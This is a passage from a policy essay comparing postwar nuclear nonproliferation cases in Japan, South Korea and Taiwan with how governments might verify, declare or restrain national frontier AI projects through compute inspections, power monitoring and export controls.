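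Most polls still show support for the principles. NHK, the public broadcaster, found in August 2026 that 59 percent of respondents wanted to keep them. A *Nikkei* poll in December 2025 found a narrower margin, with 46 percent for keeping them and 39 percent for a review. Tuổi Trẻ's *Nhiều bài toán khi Nhật muốn nới lỏng 'ba nguyên tắc'*, a Vietnamese account of the debate, cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that the political risk to Takaichi may be modest. Carnegie also suggests that stronger American deterrence would leave Japan under less pressure to build its own weapons. This fits Samuels and Schoff's argument, and it means relaxing the ban on admitting nuclear weapons could make the other two principles easier to keep.

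Foreign governments may nevertheless pay more attention to the direction of policy than to the wording of one exception. Japan's government was also considering dropping a reference to the non-nuclear principles from its rules on arms exports. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) reports that even some in the ruling party feared this would make Japan seem to be taking the principles lightly.

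A plan to study nuclear-powered submarines could affect safeguards more directly. Submarine fuel is not a weapon, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it, and the IAEA's standard agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of routine inspection while a submarine uses it. In 1965 the Japanese government interpreted the Atomic Energy Basic Act as ruling out nuclear propulsion for its navy as long as ordinary ships did not commonly use it. Defense minister Shinjiro Koizumi said on 1 December that this interpretation stood but that the constitution did not forbid nuclear propulsion, according to HK01's *日本防衛相認為引進核潛艇不違憲* (2026). If Japan began operating nuclear-powered submarines, some of its nuclear material would be outside routine inspection for the first time since it joined the treaty.

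## How a country could show restraint in AI

Other governments could recognise Japan's nuclear restraint partly because inspectors could measure its plutonium and a treaty banned it from building a bomb. A country with a national AI project could let inspectors measure how much computing power it uses, but would struggle to prove that its models had no military purpose. It would also have no agreed standard of restraint to meet, because no AI treaty defines a forbidden threshold.

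The Council of Europe's AI convention, which Japan signed in February 2025, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't limit model capabilities or cover national defense. South Korean law sets a threshold for large training runs, but developers that cross it may continue training if they meet extra safety duties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, with continuous checks inside declared data centers, but it is only a proposal.

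### What inspectors could count

A government could first declare its large data centers, the accelerators in each, and every training run above a certain size. Inspectors could then compare the declaration with satellite images, purchase records and the sites themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' documents could help expose hidden data centers, because these need many specialized components besides chips. A government might still evade the checks by splitting a run among many small sites, a method developers are improving, but informants and records of who has handled each chip could still reveal such a run. South Korea publishes how many accelerators its government buys, but no country gives foreign inspectors a full account of its training runs.

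Even an honest declaration of computing power would be a poor guide to a model's ability, since Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 with a small fraction of the computation. An inspector can infer far more about a possible bomb from a known amount of plutonium.

Measuring chip use would help inspectors test whether the declarations are true. Chips could log their activity, and devices on the network could record the data passing between them. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Matching results would confirm that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, point out that logs and network devices require inspectors to trust hardware under the operator's control. They prefer sensors outside the computers, such as a power meter clamped to a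 supply cable. No international body uses any of these methods to inspect AI projects.

Location checks would show whether chips had moved to a secret site, but not what the chips were computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data center gates as highly feasible within two years, since most sites already have fences and cameras. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. However, someone who copied the chip's secret key could answer from another place. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software for its customers.

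Outside testing comes closest to measuring what other governments fear. Testers can ask a finished model to find software flaws or plan an attack, and British and American government institutes have tested companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. But a government could submit a weaker version, keep a second model secret, or train the approved model further. Testers also learn little about what the country could build next, which is what matters for AI latency.

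Published limits on military use are the easiest to announce and the hardest to check. Japan and South Korea have both endorsed a 2023 American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI. About 60 countries, but not China, endorsed non-binding guidelines at a summit South Korea hosted in September 2024. Neither document provides for inspections. A government could break such a promise by copying a civilian model onto a military network, and outsiders would see almost no sign of it.

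### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) tries to explain why governments have managed to control some technologies with civilian uses but not others. The first factor is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian activity. If the two look alike, inspectors need to look closely. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology may expose military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail in a "dead zone" where both problems occur.

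They tested this on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology all spent time in the dead zone. During that time, governments reached an agreement on only one of them, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

Nuclear plants fall outside the dead zone because the technology is isolated. Inspectors have to go inside to check what a plant is making, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

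A technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could tell them apart, and the two governments limited missiles without on-site inspections.

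Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI only in their conclusion, where they expect it to fall into the dead zone. It was not among the 24 cases they tested, but it fits the description well. Civilian and military models can run on the same chips and come from the same training process, and converting one into the other may take only a little further training. To find out what a model is for, inspectors might need its parameters and the instructions and data its users give it, which would reveal trade secrets, customers' information and perhaps military plans.

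The argument is convincing for limits on military use but weaker for limits on the size of a project. An inspector can count accelerators or measure power without knowing a model's purpose, and a meter outside the building exposes far less than access to the model would. But a limit on size would restrict civilian AI as much as military AI.

A government could also make its restraint easier to see by building a data center without the fast connections between racks that a frontier training run needs. The site could still run finished models for many tasks, because these fit within a single rack. This signal would gradually weaken as methods for training across slow connections improve.

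Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments limit what others do with AI instead of which systems they have. A ban on AI attacks against power grids, for example, would not require anyone to inspect a model. But a victim could respond only after an attack had done damage.

### Could an outsider recognise a training run?

A cluster of 50,000 accelerators could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 130 days. Kimpson and colleagues assume that each accelerator board draws up to 850 watts for its work plus a constant 250 watts, so the cluster would draw up to 55 megawatts. This leaves out much of the other equipment. Nvidia's server with eight B200 accelerators draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, so the cluster's 6,250 servers would need about 89 megawatts. Cooling might bring the total to around 100 megawatts.

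Newer chips need more power but also perform more computation. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which holds 72 accelerators, draws between 190 and 230 kilowatts. A cluster of 50,000 accelerators would draw 132 to 160 megawatts.

Satellite images and the power company's records could reveal a site of this size, but they would be weak evidence of its purpose. Training keeps thousands of accelerators near full power for days or months. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) notes that use of finished models tends to rise at the start of the working day. An operator could blur the difference by giving idle chips other work at night.

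Measuring power much more often would help distinguish training from serving users. During training, the accelerators calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. Their power falls by about 30 percent during each exchange. If all 50,000 accelerators worked on one training run, their combined draw would swing by 50,000 × 850 × 0.3 watts, or about 13 megawatts, each cycle. When accelerators serve users, their power doesn't rise and fall together, because requests arrive at different times and the mix of work keeps changing.

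Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data center and used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research to track the rhythm of its power use as it sped up and slowed down. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method recognised at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so a normal electricity bill is not detailed enough.

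The method raises a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute periods, or about three times a day at a site that does no training. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a whole day's readings, which cut the risk of a false alarm to about 0.1 percent. Of the eight ways they tried to hide a run, only extreme changes in the amount of work between exchanges hid more than about a quarter of the five-minute periods. Such changes waste computation, because the model learns less from each piece of data when it processes very large amounts before updating its parameters. The table applies their measurements of this waste to the 130-day run.

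| Operator's method | Five-minute periods that look innocent | Runs caught within a day | Extra computation | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | Up to 4% | Practically all | None | 130 days |
| Occasional very long steps | 55% | 100% | 267% | 477 days |
| Steps of widely varying length, with a normal average | 73% | 87% | 93% | 251 days |

The 87 percent figure is probably too reassuring. The runs that escaped detection had a rhythm within a fairly narrow range, and an operator who knew this could deliberately choose one in that range. The overhead of hiding is also uncertain, because Kimpson and colleagues measured it on a model with only 30 million parameters.

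An operator could avoid that cost by installing batteries between the accelerators and the meter to smooth out the swings. Data centers may install such equipment anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then need a meter between the batteries and the accelerators. Some ordinary work, such as processing large batches of documents, could also look like training. The method has so far worked only on simulated data centers, although researchers using a much faster probe on individual chips distinguished training from other work 97 percent of the time.

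An outsider with only satellite images and electricity bills couldn't reliably tell whether a data center was training a model or running one for users. With a meter taking rapid readings on the supply cable, which the host country would have to allow, the outsider probably could, if the operator made no effort to hide what it was doing. But the outsider couldn't learn from the meter how capable the model was or whether the armed forces wanted it. If the country were allowed to train smaller models, those runs would be hard to tell from a forbidden one.

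### What the three countries disclose

South Korea comes closest to requiring developers to report large training runs. Under its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations may have to adopt a risk management plan, protect users and report to the science ministry on how they did so, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials believed no existing model met the law's criteria. Epoch AI, however, estimates that training Grok 4 took five times the threshold number of operations. The officials may have doubted such estimates, or the model may not have met another of the law's criteria. The draft decree applied the duty only to models that also met further published criteria, according to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners.

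On the earlier assumptions, the 10,000 Rubin chips in the government's planned frontier project could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in five or six weeks. Yet the law would do little to reassure North Korea or China. Developers report to Seoul, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government also promised at least a year without investigations or penalties. Most important, the law doesn't cover systems designated for defense or security use only, as Chambers and Partners notes, and those would worry a rival most.

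Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes AI. An outline published by Japanese Law Translation, a government website, links national security with maintaining research and development capabilities. This looks more like an intention to maintain AI latency than a promise to limit it. The government can investigate misuse that harms citizens, but the law sets no penalties. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that officials are widely expected to publicly name companies that don't cooperate. Several Japanese companies, including NEC and NTT, have also published voluntary reports on their risk management under a scheme run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

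Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, calls for transparency and safety but sets no reporting threshold for training runs. The Ministry of Digital Affairs promises evaluation tools and a risk classification system in *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*. The ministry has since issued the first version of that system, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The government AI safety institutes of Japan and South Korea became founding members of an international network for testing AI in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members have tested models together, including in languages other than English. The network lets Japan and South Korea share methods and build trust with friendly governments, but it doesn't inspect its members' data centers, and China does not belong to it. Taiwan isn't a member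 either, so it lacks even this limited way of showing other governments what its models can do.

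## How the United States stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programs

The United States made South Korea give up a French reprocessing plant in January 1976, made Taiwan dismantle a reprocessing laboratory in 1977, and ended Taiwan's remaining weapons work in 1988. Its leverage came mostly from exports and loans that its allies wanted, though they also risked losing American protection. Both governments returned to nuclear work when that protection looked doubtful. South Korea now wants American consent for the enrichment and reprocessing that Washington opposed fifty years ago.

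### Park Chung-hee's program

Early in 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division, 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. The division left in 1971 over the strong objections of Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled the country. Park had already seen Washington respond cautiously to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969. *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified documents, cites the historian Se Young Jang's conclusion that Park feared the United States would abandon South Korea if wider American strategy required it. Nixon also approached China without consulting Seoul, which gave Park another reason to worry.

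Park started a secret weapons program, known as Project 890, in the early 1970s. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) describes a two-stage plan to buy heavy-water power reactors and a research reactor from Canada, then reprocessing technology from the French company Saint-Gobain. Heavy-water reactors suit a weapons program because operators can change the fuel while the reactor is running, so they can remove it before much plutonium-240 builds up.

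In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canadian officials became reluctant to sell South Korea a research reactor, and American officials began to look harder at who else was buying such equipment. That July the US embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior South Korean defence planners eventually wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons. By November Kissinger's staff had received a report that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted bombs by 1977. American intelligence thought South Korea could have them by 1980 if it broke its safeguards commitments.

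A longer American study in January 1975 estimated that South Korea could take up to ten years to build a nuclear weapon and the missiles to carry it. In March, the US National Security Council (1975) concluded that South Korea was in the initial stages of a weapons program.

American officials disagreed about what Park had decided. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought he wanted either a bomb or the ability to build one at short notice. Its science bureau thought he might only be developing a capability to use later, which would now be called hedging. The science bureau also doubted how hard Washington could fairly press a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty over a small plant that could have a peaceful purpose. South Korea had ratified the treaty in April 1975, largely because Canada had made this a condition of the reactor sale.

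### The campaign against the French plant

Kissinger was slow to approve a campaign against the plant. In July 1975 the State Department recommended asking South Korea to cancel it, and he did not agree. Three senior State Department officials, Habib, Vest and Lord, tried again in a memo, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*. They guessed that he was worried about putting undue pressure on an already uncertain ally. Two White House staff members had warned that even if Washington stopped the plant, South Korea would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb, and the United States could not give it the long-term nuclear guarantees it seemed to want.

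Kissinger approved the approach once the French and Canadians had accepted the American reasoning. France's representative at the IAEA had said that there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales and that his government would not object as long as Saint-Gobain recovered its costs. Seoul had also accepted that it needed American permission to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors.

Richard Sneider, the American ambassador, had been urging a firm approach since the spring. He first asked the science minister, Choe Hyung-sup, to cancel the plant, and Choe replied that his government wanted it as a learning tool. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused outright. He said South Korea would lose credibility with France if it cancelled, and pointed out that Japan was doing the same thing even though it had not ratified the treaty. Japan's plant at Tokai was much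 larger than the one South Korea wanted.

The comparison with Japan was the best argument the South Koreans had, and Sneider admitted that the unequal treatment caused resentment. American officials answered that Japan had a much bigger nuclear industry and had made its plans years earlier, when reprocessing seemed more promising. Sneider added that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the border zone between the two Koreas, so a plant there would not alarm North Korea, China and the Soviet Union in the same way. When a South Korean official offered to open the plant to American inspectors, an American official replied that the United States objected to any plutonium plant in South Korea, however good the inspections.

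In October Robert Ingersoll, Kissinger's deputy, told the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted running. That is two and a half significant quantities. Hahm, who had argued that the plant was too small to matter for weapons, called the point "devastating" and conceded his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted. But on 23 October Lho told Sneider that cancelling was impossible at that stage.

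### The levers

Park's government apparently expected the Americans to back down. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, thought the South Koreans were partly bluffing too, and recommended increasing the pressure. Sneider had proposed asking Park to postpone the plant for two or three years while hinting that Washington understood his interest in a weapons option. Habib and Lord rejected the hint because it would seem to approve a South Korean bomb and would let Seoul demand new concessions whenever the United States wanted to withdraw troops.

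Kissinger approved their plan on 2 December. The table sets out what it offered and threatened.

| Lever | What Washington planned to say or do | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor finance | Withdraw a request to Congress for $249 million in credits for the Kori-2 power reactor | France was also interested in selling reactors |
| Fuel | Refuse permission to reprocess American-supplied fuel | South Korea might obtain fuel elsewhere |
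| Technology | Warn that government cooperation would suffer; offer training, help with making ordinary fuel and support for a shared regional plant | Existing contracts would continue |
| Canada | Ask it to press Seoul at the same time | Canada wanted to sell its reactors |
| France | Ask it not to hurry the contract | France hoped for reactor orders from Seoul |
| The alliance | Warn that a plutonium plant could seriously affect political and security relations | The United States needed a stable South Korea |

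Canada was important because it could veto the reprocessing of fuel from the reactors it was selling, and the sale was not yet final. If both Canada and the United States refused permission, the plant would have little fuel to process.

Habib and Lord said their plan did not include threats to the security relationship, but the proposed talking points came close to making one, because Seoul was unlikely to miss the implication of a warning about "political and security relationships". Washington presented damage to those relationships as a result of how others would react, which let it raise the subject without committing to withdraw any troops.

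According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, Sneider asked more bluntly that December whether South Korea was prepared to risk losing American technology and finance, as well as its political and security partnership with the United States. Seoul gave up the French plant in January 1976. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* attributes the decision to strong American pressure, together with Canadian and French cooperation.

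South Korea lost its planned source of separated plutonium but kept its power reactors, American financing and access to less sensitive technology. These terms suited a country short of energy, but not Park if he still wanted a bomb. In May 1976 Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, told his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review its entire relationship with South Korea if the country insisted on nuclear weapons. This was the clearest threat to the alliance on record, and it came after South Korea had made its main concession.

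### Nuclear work after 1976

Project 890, South Korea's nuclear weapons project, continued for most of a year after the French contract ended, until Park suspended it in December 1976. The main evidence is a CIA report from June 1978, which the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* calls the most important of the declassified documents. Park's scientists kept working on missiles and nuclear fuel, which would have shortened a later weapons program. The Nautilus Institute's account also describes US threats to break the alliance over South Korea's nuclear efforts after 1975.

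Jimmy Carter then made the problem worse by promising to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. In 1977 the South Korean foreign minister told parliament that his country did not intend to build nuclear weapons but could decide for itself if its security required them. South Korea discussed reprocessing with France again in 1978, and Oberdorfer reports that Carter personally persuaded the French president to end the talks. Carter suspended the troop withdrawal in July 1979.

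The evidence suggests that South Korea's program ended gradually, although the Pulitzer Center dates its official end to Carter's retreat. The weapons project had been on hold since 1976, but related work continued until after Park's assassination in October 1979. General Chun Doo-hwan, who succeeded Park after a coup, needed American recognition. Ronald Reagan received him at the White House in February 1981 and promised to keep the troops in place. Chun cut back the institutes that had worked on nuclear weapons and missiles and dismissed hundreds of researchers.

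Some South Korean scientists still carried out secret experiments. In 1982 they separated less than a gram of plutonium, and in 2000 others used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. South Korea disclosed the experiments in 2004, after accepting stricter inspections. The quantities were far too small for a weapon, but the experiments gave Washington a reason to remain cautious about South Korean requests for sensitive technology.

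In 1992 South Korea also agreed with North Korea that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke the agreement and later declared it void. South Korea has kept to it so far.

### Taiwan

Taiwan began its program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Its military-run Institute of Nuclear Energy Research bought a Canadian research reactor similar to the one India used, and the reactor started in 1973. Taiwan also tried to buy a reprocessing plant, but its European suppliers backed out. Habib and Lord noted that France had blocked one such sale for its own diplomatic reasons.

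The institute then built a small reprocessing laboratory itself. In 1976 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its records, and American officials suspected that Taiwan was secretly preparing to separate plutonium. That September Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier, promised Washington that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. American experts who visited early in 1977 were not satisfied, so Washington also demanded that Taiwan shut down the research reactor for a time, dismantle the laboratory and send the United States 863 grams of plutonium. Taiwan agreed because it was relying on American reactors and fuel for its new power stations.

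In 1979 the United States recognised Beijing as the government of China and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. Taiwan's scientists resumed weapons-related work in the 1980s, including computer simulations of a bomb and a new plutonium laboratory. David Albright and Andrea Stricker (2018) conclude in *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* that Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to, which would have made it a threshold state by the definition used earlier.

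Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, was secretly working for the CIA and left for the United States in January 1988 with evidence about the program. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, died days later. American officials quickly demanded that his successor, Lee Teng-hui, shut down the research reactor and dismantle the new laboratory, and Lee agreed. Taiwan also returned heavy water and spent fuel. Chang's evidence made it pointless for Taiwan to argue, as Seoul had in 1975, that the work was only for study.

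Taiwan's renunciation is now part of its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The 2014 version bars Taiwan from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel.

### Why both governments gave in

Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), a study of West Germany, argues that a patron can stop an ally from pursuing a bomb by threatening to abandon it if it continues and promising to protect it if it stops. This should work best on an ally that depends heavily on the patron's armed forces. South Korea fits the theory fairly well, because it relied on American troops. But the State Department avoided explicitly threatening the alliance in November 1975, so if fear of abandonment moved Park, he mostly had to infer the threat.

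Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, puts more weight on economic sanctions. He argues that they work best as a threat. Governments that depend on the United States tend to give in or never start a weapons program, so Washington imposes sanctions mainly on those prepared to bear them, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are. American laws of 1976 and 1977 made the threat more believable by requiring Washington to cut off aid to many countries that bought enrichment or reprocessing technology. Those laws came too late to explain Seoul's decision in January 1976 to cancel its reprocessing plant, but congressional committees had already warned that credits for the Kori-2 reactor would probably not be approved unless South Korea did so.

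Alexander Lanoszka reached a similar conclusion in *Atomic Assurance* (2018), finding that an ally's economic and technological dependence did more to stop a program that had already begun than threats to the alliance did. The documents from 1975 support this, since withholding reactor credits was the most definite punishment the United States threatened. They are not conclusive, because nobody has Park's own account of his decision and some American records of the crucial meetings remain secret. In *The Failed Plan*, Kwanghoon Han criticizes earlier research for describing American influence on Seoul without fully explaining how it worked.

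Renewed American assurances explain South Korea's later years better than they explain its decision in 1976. South Korean interest in reprocessing revived when Carter planned to withdraw troops, and the remaining work ended after Reagan promised to keep them. But Chun was also unusually weak and needed American approval, so the promise was not the only change. Taiwan is a clear exception, because it gave up its program in 1988 even though the United States had ended their defense treaty and offered nothing comparable in return.

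Etel Solingen's argument, used earlier to explain Japan's restraint, is that governments committed to exports and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programs even though they had adopted export-led growth in the 1960s, so her argument cannot explain why they began, but it does help explain why they were easy to pressure. The United States bought nearly half of Taiwan's exports in the mid-1980s, so defying Washington would have put Taiwan's whole economy at risk.

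The most convincing explanation combines these arguments. Doubts about American protection made a bomb attractive, while dependence on American credit, technology and markets made trying to build one economically risky. As White House staff had warned, stopping the plant did not address these doubts, so the work could start again.

### When a threat against an ally is believable

Park could reasonably doubt that the United States would leave South Korea, because a patron that abandons an ally also harms itself. The United States kept troops there partly to protect Japan and to prevent another war, and both reasons would remain if Park built a bomb. Leaving might also make a bomb more likely, since an ally with no protector has a stronger reason to want one.

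Threats of smaller punishments are more credible. By refusing $249 million in reactor credits, the United States would have lost a sale and some goodwill, but its military position would not have weakened. The threat was stronger because the State Department could truthfully say that Congress would probably block the credits whatever Kissinger wanted. An ally has a better chance of talking a president out of a punishment than of persuading a hostile committee.

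The numbers below are invented. Suppose that keeping the French plant was worth 30 units to Park, and that he weighted each threat by the chance that Washington would carry it out.

| Threat | Loss to South Korea | Chance that Washington acts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the reactor credits | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| End cooperation on nuclear technology | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| End the alliance | 500 | 2% | 10 |
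| All three together | | | 37 |

No single threat outweighs the value of the plant, but together they do. If any one disappeared, the total would fall below 30 and Park would keep the plant. Even a 2 percent chance of losing the alliance matters, because the loss would be so large.

This also explains why Carter's troop withdrawal weakened American influence. A threat to leave works only if the patron will stay when the ally complies. If the troops are going anyway, the ally has nothing to gain by giving up its weapons program, and a bomb becomes more valuable to it. Taiwan was in a similar position after 1979, although its dependence on American trade and arms gave Washington other ways to punish it.

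The patron also has to stop other suppliers from replacing it. Habib and Lord worried that France might sell South Korea both reactors and a reprocessing plant, which would have greatly weakened the American threat to withhold credits. French cooperation probably mattered as much as anything Sneider said in Seoul. A patron's threat against an ally it needs is thus most believable when carrying it out would do the patron little harm, when the ally cannot find a substitute elsewhere, and when the patron will clearly keep its promises if the ally complies.

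### South Korea's new request

South Korea still needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel covered by its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that requires it. Seoul has long wanted more freedom. The two governments extended an earlier agreement until March 2016 to allow time to negotiate new terms (Dalnoki-Veress and Pomper, *Dealing With South Korea’s Spent Fuel Challenges Without Pyroprocessing*). The replacement set up further consultations but did not give South Korea the broad advance consent that Japan has had since 1988.

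President Lee Jae Myung got a political promise in November 2025, when a joint fact sheet combined $350 billion of South Korean investment and American tariff concessions with support for nuclear-powered submarines and a path towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing (Ji, 2026, *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*). The commitments are not legally conditional on one another.

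In early June 2026, American and South Korean officials opened talks in Seoul on the nuclear commitments. They planned a second round for July, but IANS's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio* (2026) reported that Washington was busy with the Middle East and other matters. The round still had no date in early December. Lee's national security office has acknowledged that delays in the investment projects held up the security talks. A dispute over South Korea's fines on Coupang, an American-listed online retailer, has worsened relations.

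The talks may become harder even if they resume. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and they are much firmer than Republicans on nonproliferation, according to a South Korean official quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says*. South Korea's ambassador hoped that a meeting between Lee and Donald Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December would restart the talks.

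The submarines need a separate agreement because their fuel would serve a military purpose. South Korea wants to launch the first one in the mid-2030s, and according to The Korea Times' *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026), it has American consent to use uranium enriched to just below 20 percent. Reaching that level takes about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The IAEA therefore has to agree to special arrangements for fuel that leaves routine inspection, and Seoul formally asked for consultations in September. The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026) reports that no one has settled who will supply the fuel. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, has accused Washington of encouraging his neighbours to acquire such submarines, according to Infobae's *EEUU reafirmó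 su alianza con Corea del Sur tras los cambios* (2026).

Washington can no longer use reactor finance as it did in 1975. South Korea now exports reactors, and Trump has named eight large reactors among the American projects that South Korean money is supposed to finance, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement*. In October a US official said that South Korean companies' involvement in America's nuclear expansion was "almost mandatory" (The Korea Times' *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (2026)). Seoul can therefore offer investment and its companies' help in return for US consent.

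Washington is still willing to use smaller punishments. After South Korea's unification minister publicly named a suspected North Korean enrichment site in March 2026, the United States restricted some of the intelligence it shared with Seoul. Lee replaced the minister in November, although a South Korean diplomat denied that the change led to later progress on restoring the intelligence. Washington gives up much less by restricting intelligence than by withdrawing troops, so the threat is easy to believe.

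The United States also still reassures South Korea. In 2023 the two governments set up a Nuclear Consultative Group to make the American promise of nuclear protection more credible, and its seventh meeting was due in Washington on 7 and 8 December, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence* (2026).

South Korea does not count as a latent state under Fuhrmann's rule today, but it would if Washington consented and it built an enrichment plant. Seoul says the plant would serve its power stations, and its large reactor industry gives it a better commercial case than it had in 1975. But many South Korean politicians want nuclear latency for its own sake. Lee (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, reports that Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, warned in June that popular calls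 for a South Korean bomb complicate the submarine negotiations. Congress will find it harder to accept enrichment as a source of fuel the more openly South Koreans describe it as a route to a bomb.

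## How the United States could restrain or permit an ally's frontier AI project

The United States stopped South Korea's reprocessing plant in 1976 mainly by threatening to withhold exports and loans that Seoul wanted more than the plant. American companies now sell most of what an allied frontier AI project needs, so Washington has more to withhold. But an embargo would hurt those companies too, and the accelerators South Korea would lose contain South Korean memory chips. Washington has so far preferred to supply its allies' national AI projects and has complained mainly when they exclude American firms.

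### What Washington could withhold

Washington's strongest leverage is its control over the supply of accelerators. South Korea's frontier project depends on 10,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and Japan's Noetra on about 27,500, so an embargo before delivery would stop both. An embargo after delivery would work slowly, because the chips last for years. If Seoul gathered the roughly 21,000 accelerators it had secured by November into one cluster, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten months without another shipment, though the model would still fall behind the frontier.

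A full embargo would cost American industry a lot. At the price the South Korean government paid in 2026, the 260,000 accelerators Nvidia has promised the country are worth about 52 trillion won, or $39 billion. By comparison, the reactor credits Washington threatened to withhold in 1975 came to $249 million, about $1.5 billion in today's money. Washington would also have to reverse its policy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the 18 partners facing the lightest limits on accelerators, and the Trump administration declined to enforce even that rule.

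In 1975 France and Canada agreed not to undercut the American threat. Today the main alternative supplier of accelerators is China, which would gladly undercut a similar threat. But Washington warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules, and that risk would deter most Korean and Japanese companies. Kim Sung-han, a former South Korean national security adviser, said that Seoul realistically has to consult Washington before cooperating with China on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity* (2026).

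Chip-design software matters only to a country that wants its own accelerators. A US ban on software from Synopsys and Cadence could delay the next processor from a company such as South Korea's Rebellions, but it would not interrupt training on Nvidia chips. The United States stopped sales of this software to China in May 2025 and allowed them again about five weeks later, during a dispute over Chinese rare earths. A ban on sales to Taiwan would be harder to sustain, because TSMC uses the same software to prepare American companies' chips for production.

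The United States can cut off access to American models and cloud services faster than anything else. Anthropic received the June 2026 order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. and complied the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung had gained access to Mythos only that month, and Nam reports that the order blocked them too. Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted some "trusted partners" from the order on Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could serve some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. DW reports that the department lifted the controls on both models after about three weeks.

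Courts could limit the use of such cutoffs. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A cutoff would also do little to stop a project that trains on its own chips, and it might increase domestic support for the project. Ha Jung-woo, the South Korean AI official, cited the June order when he argued that the country must keep the ability to make frontier models.

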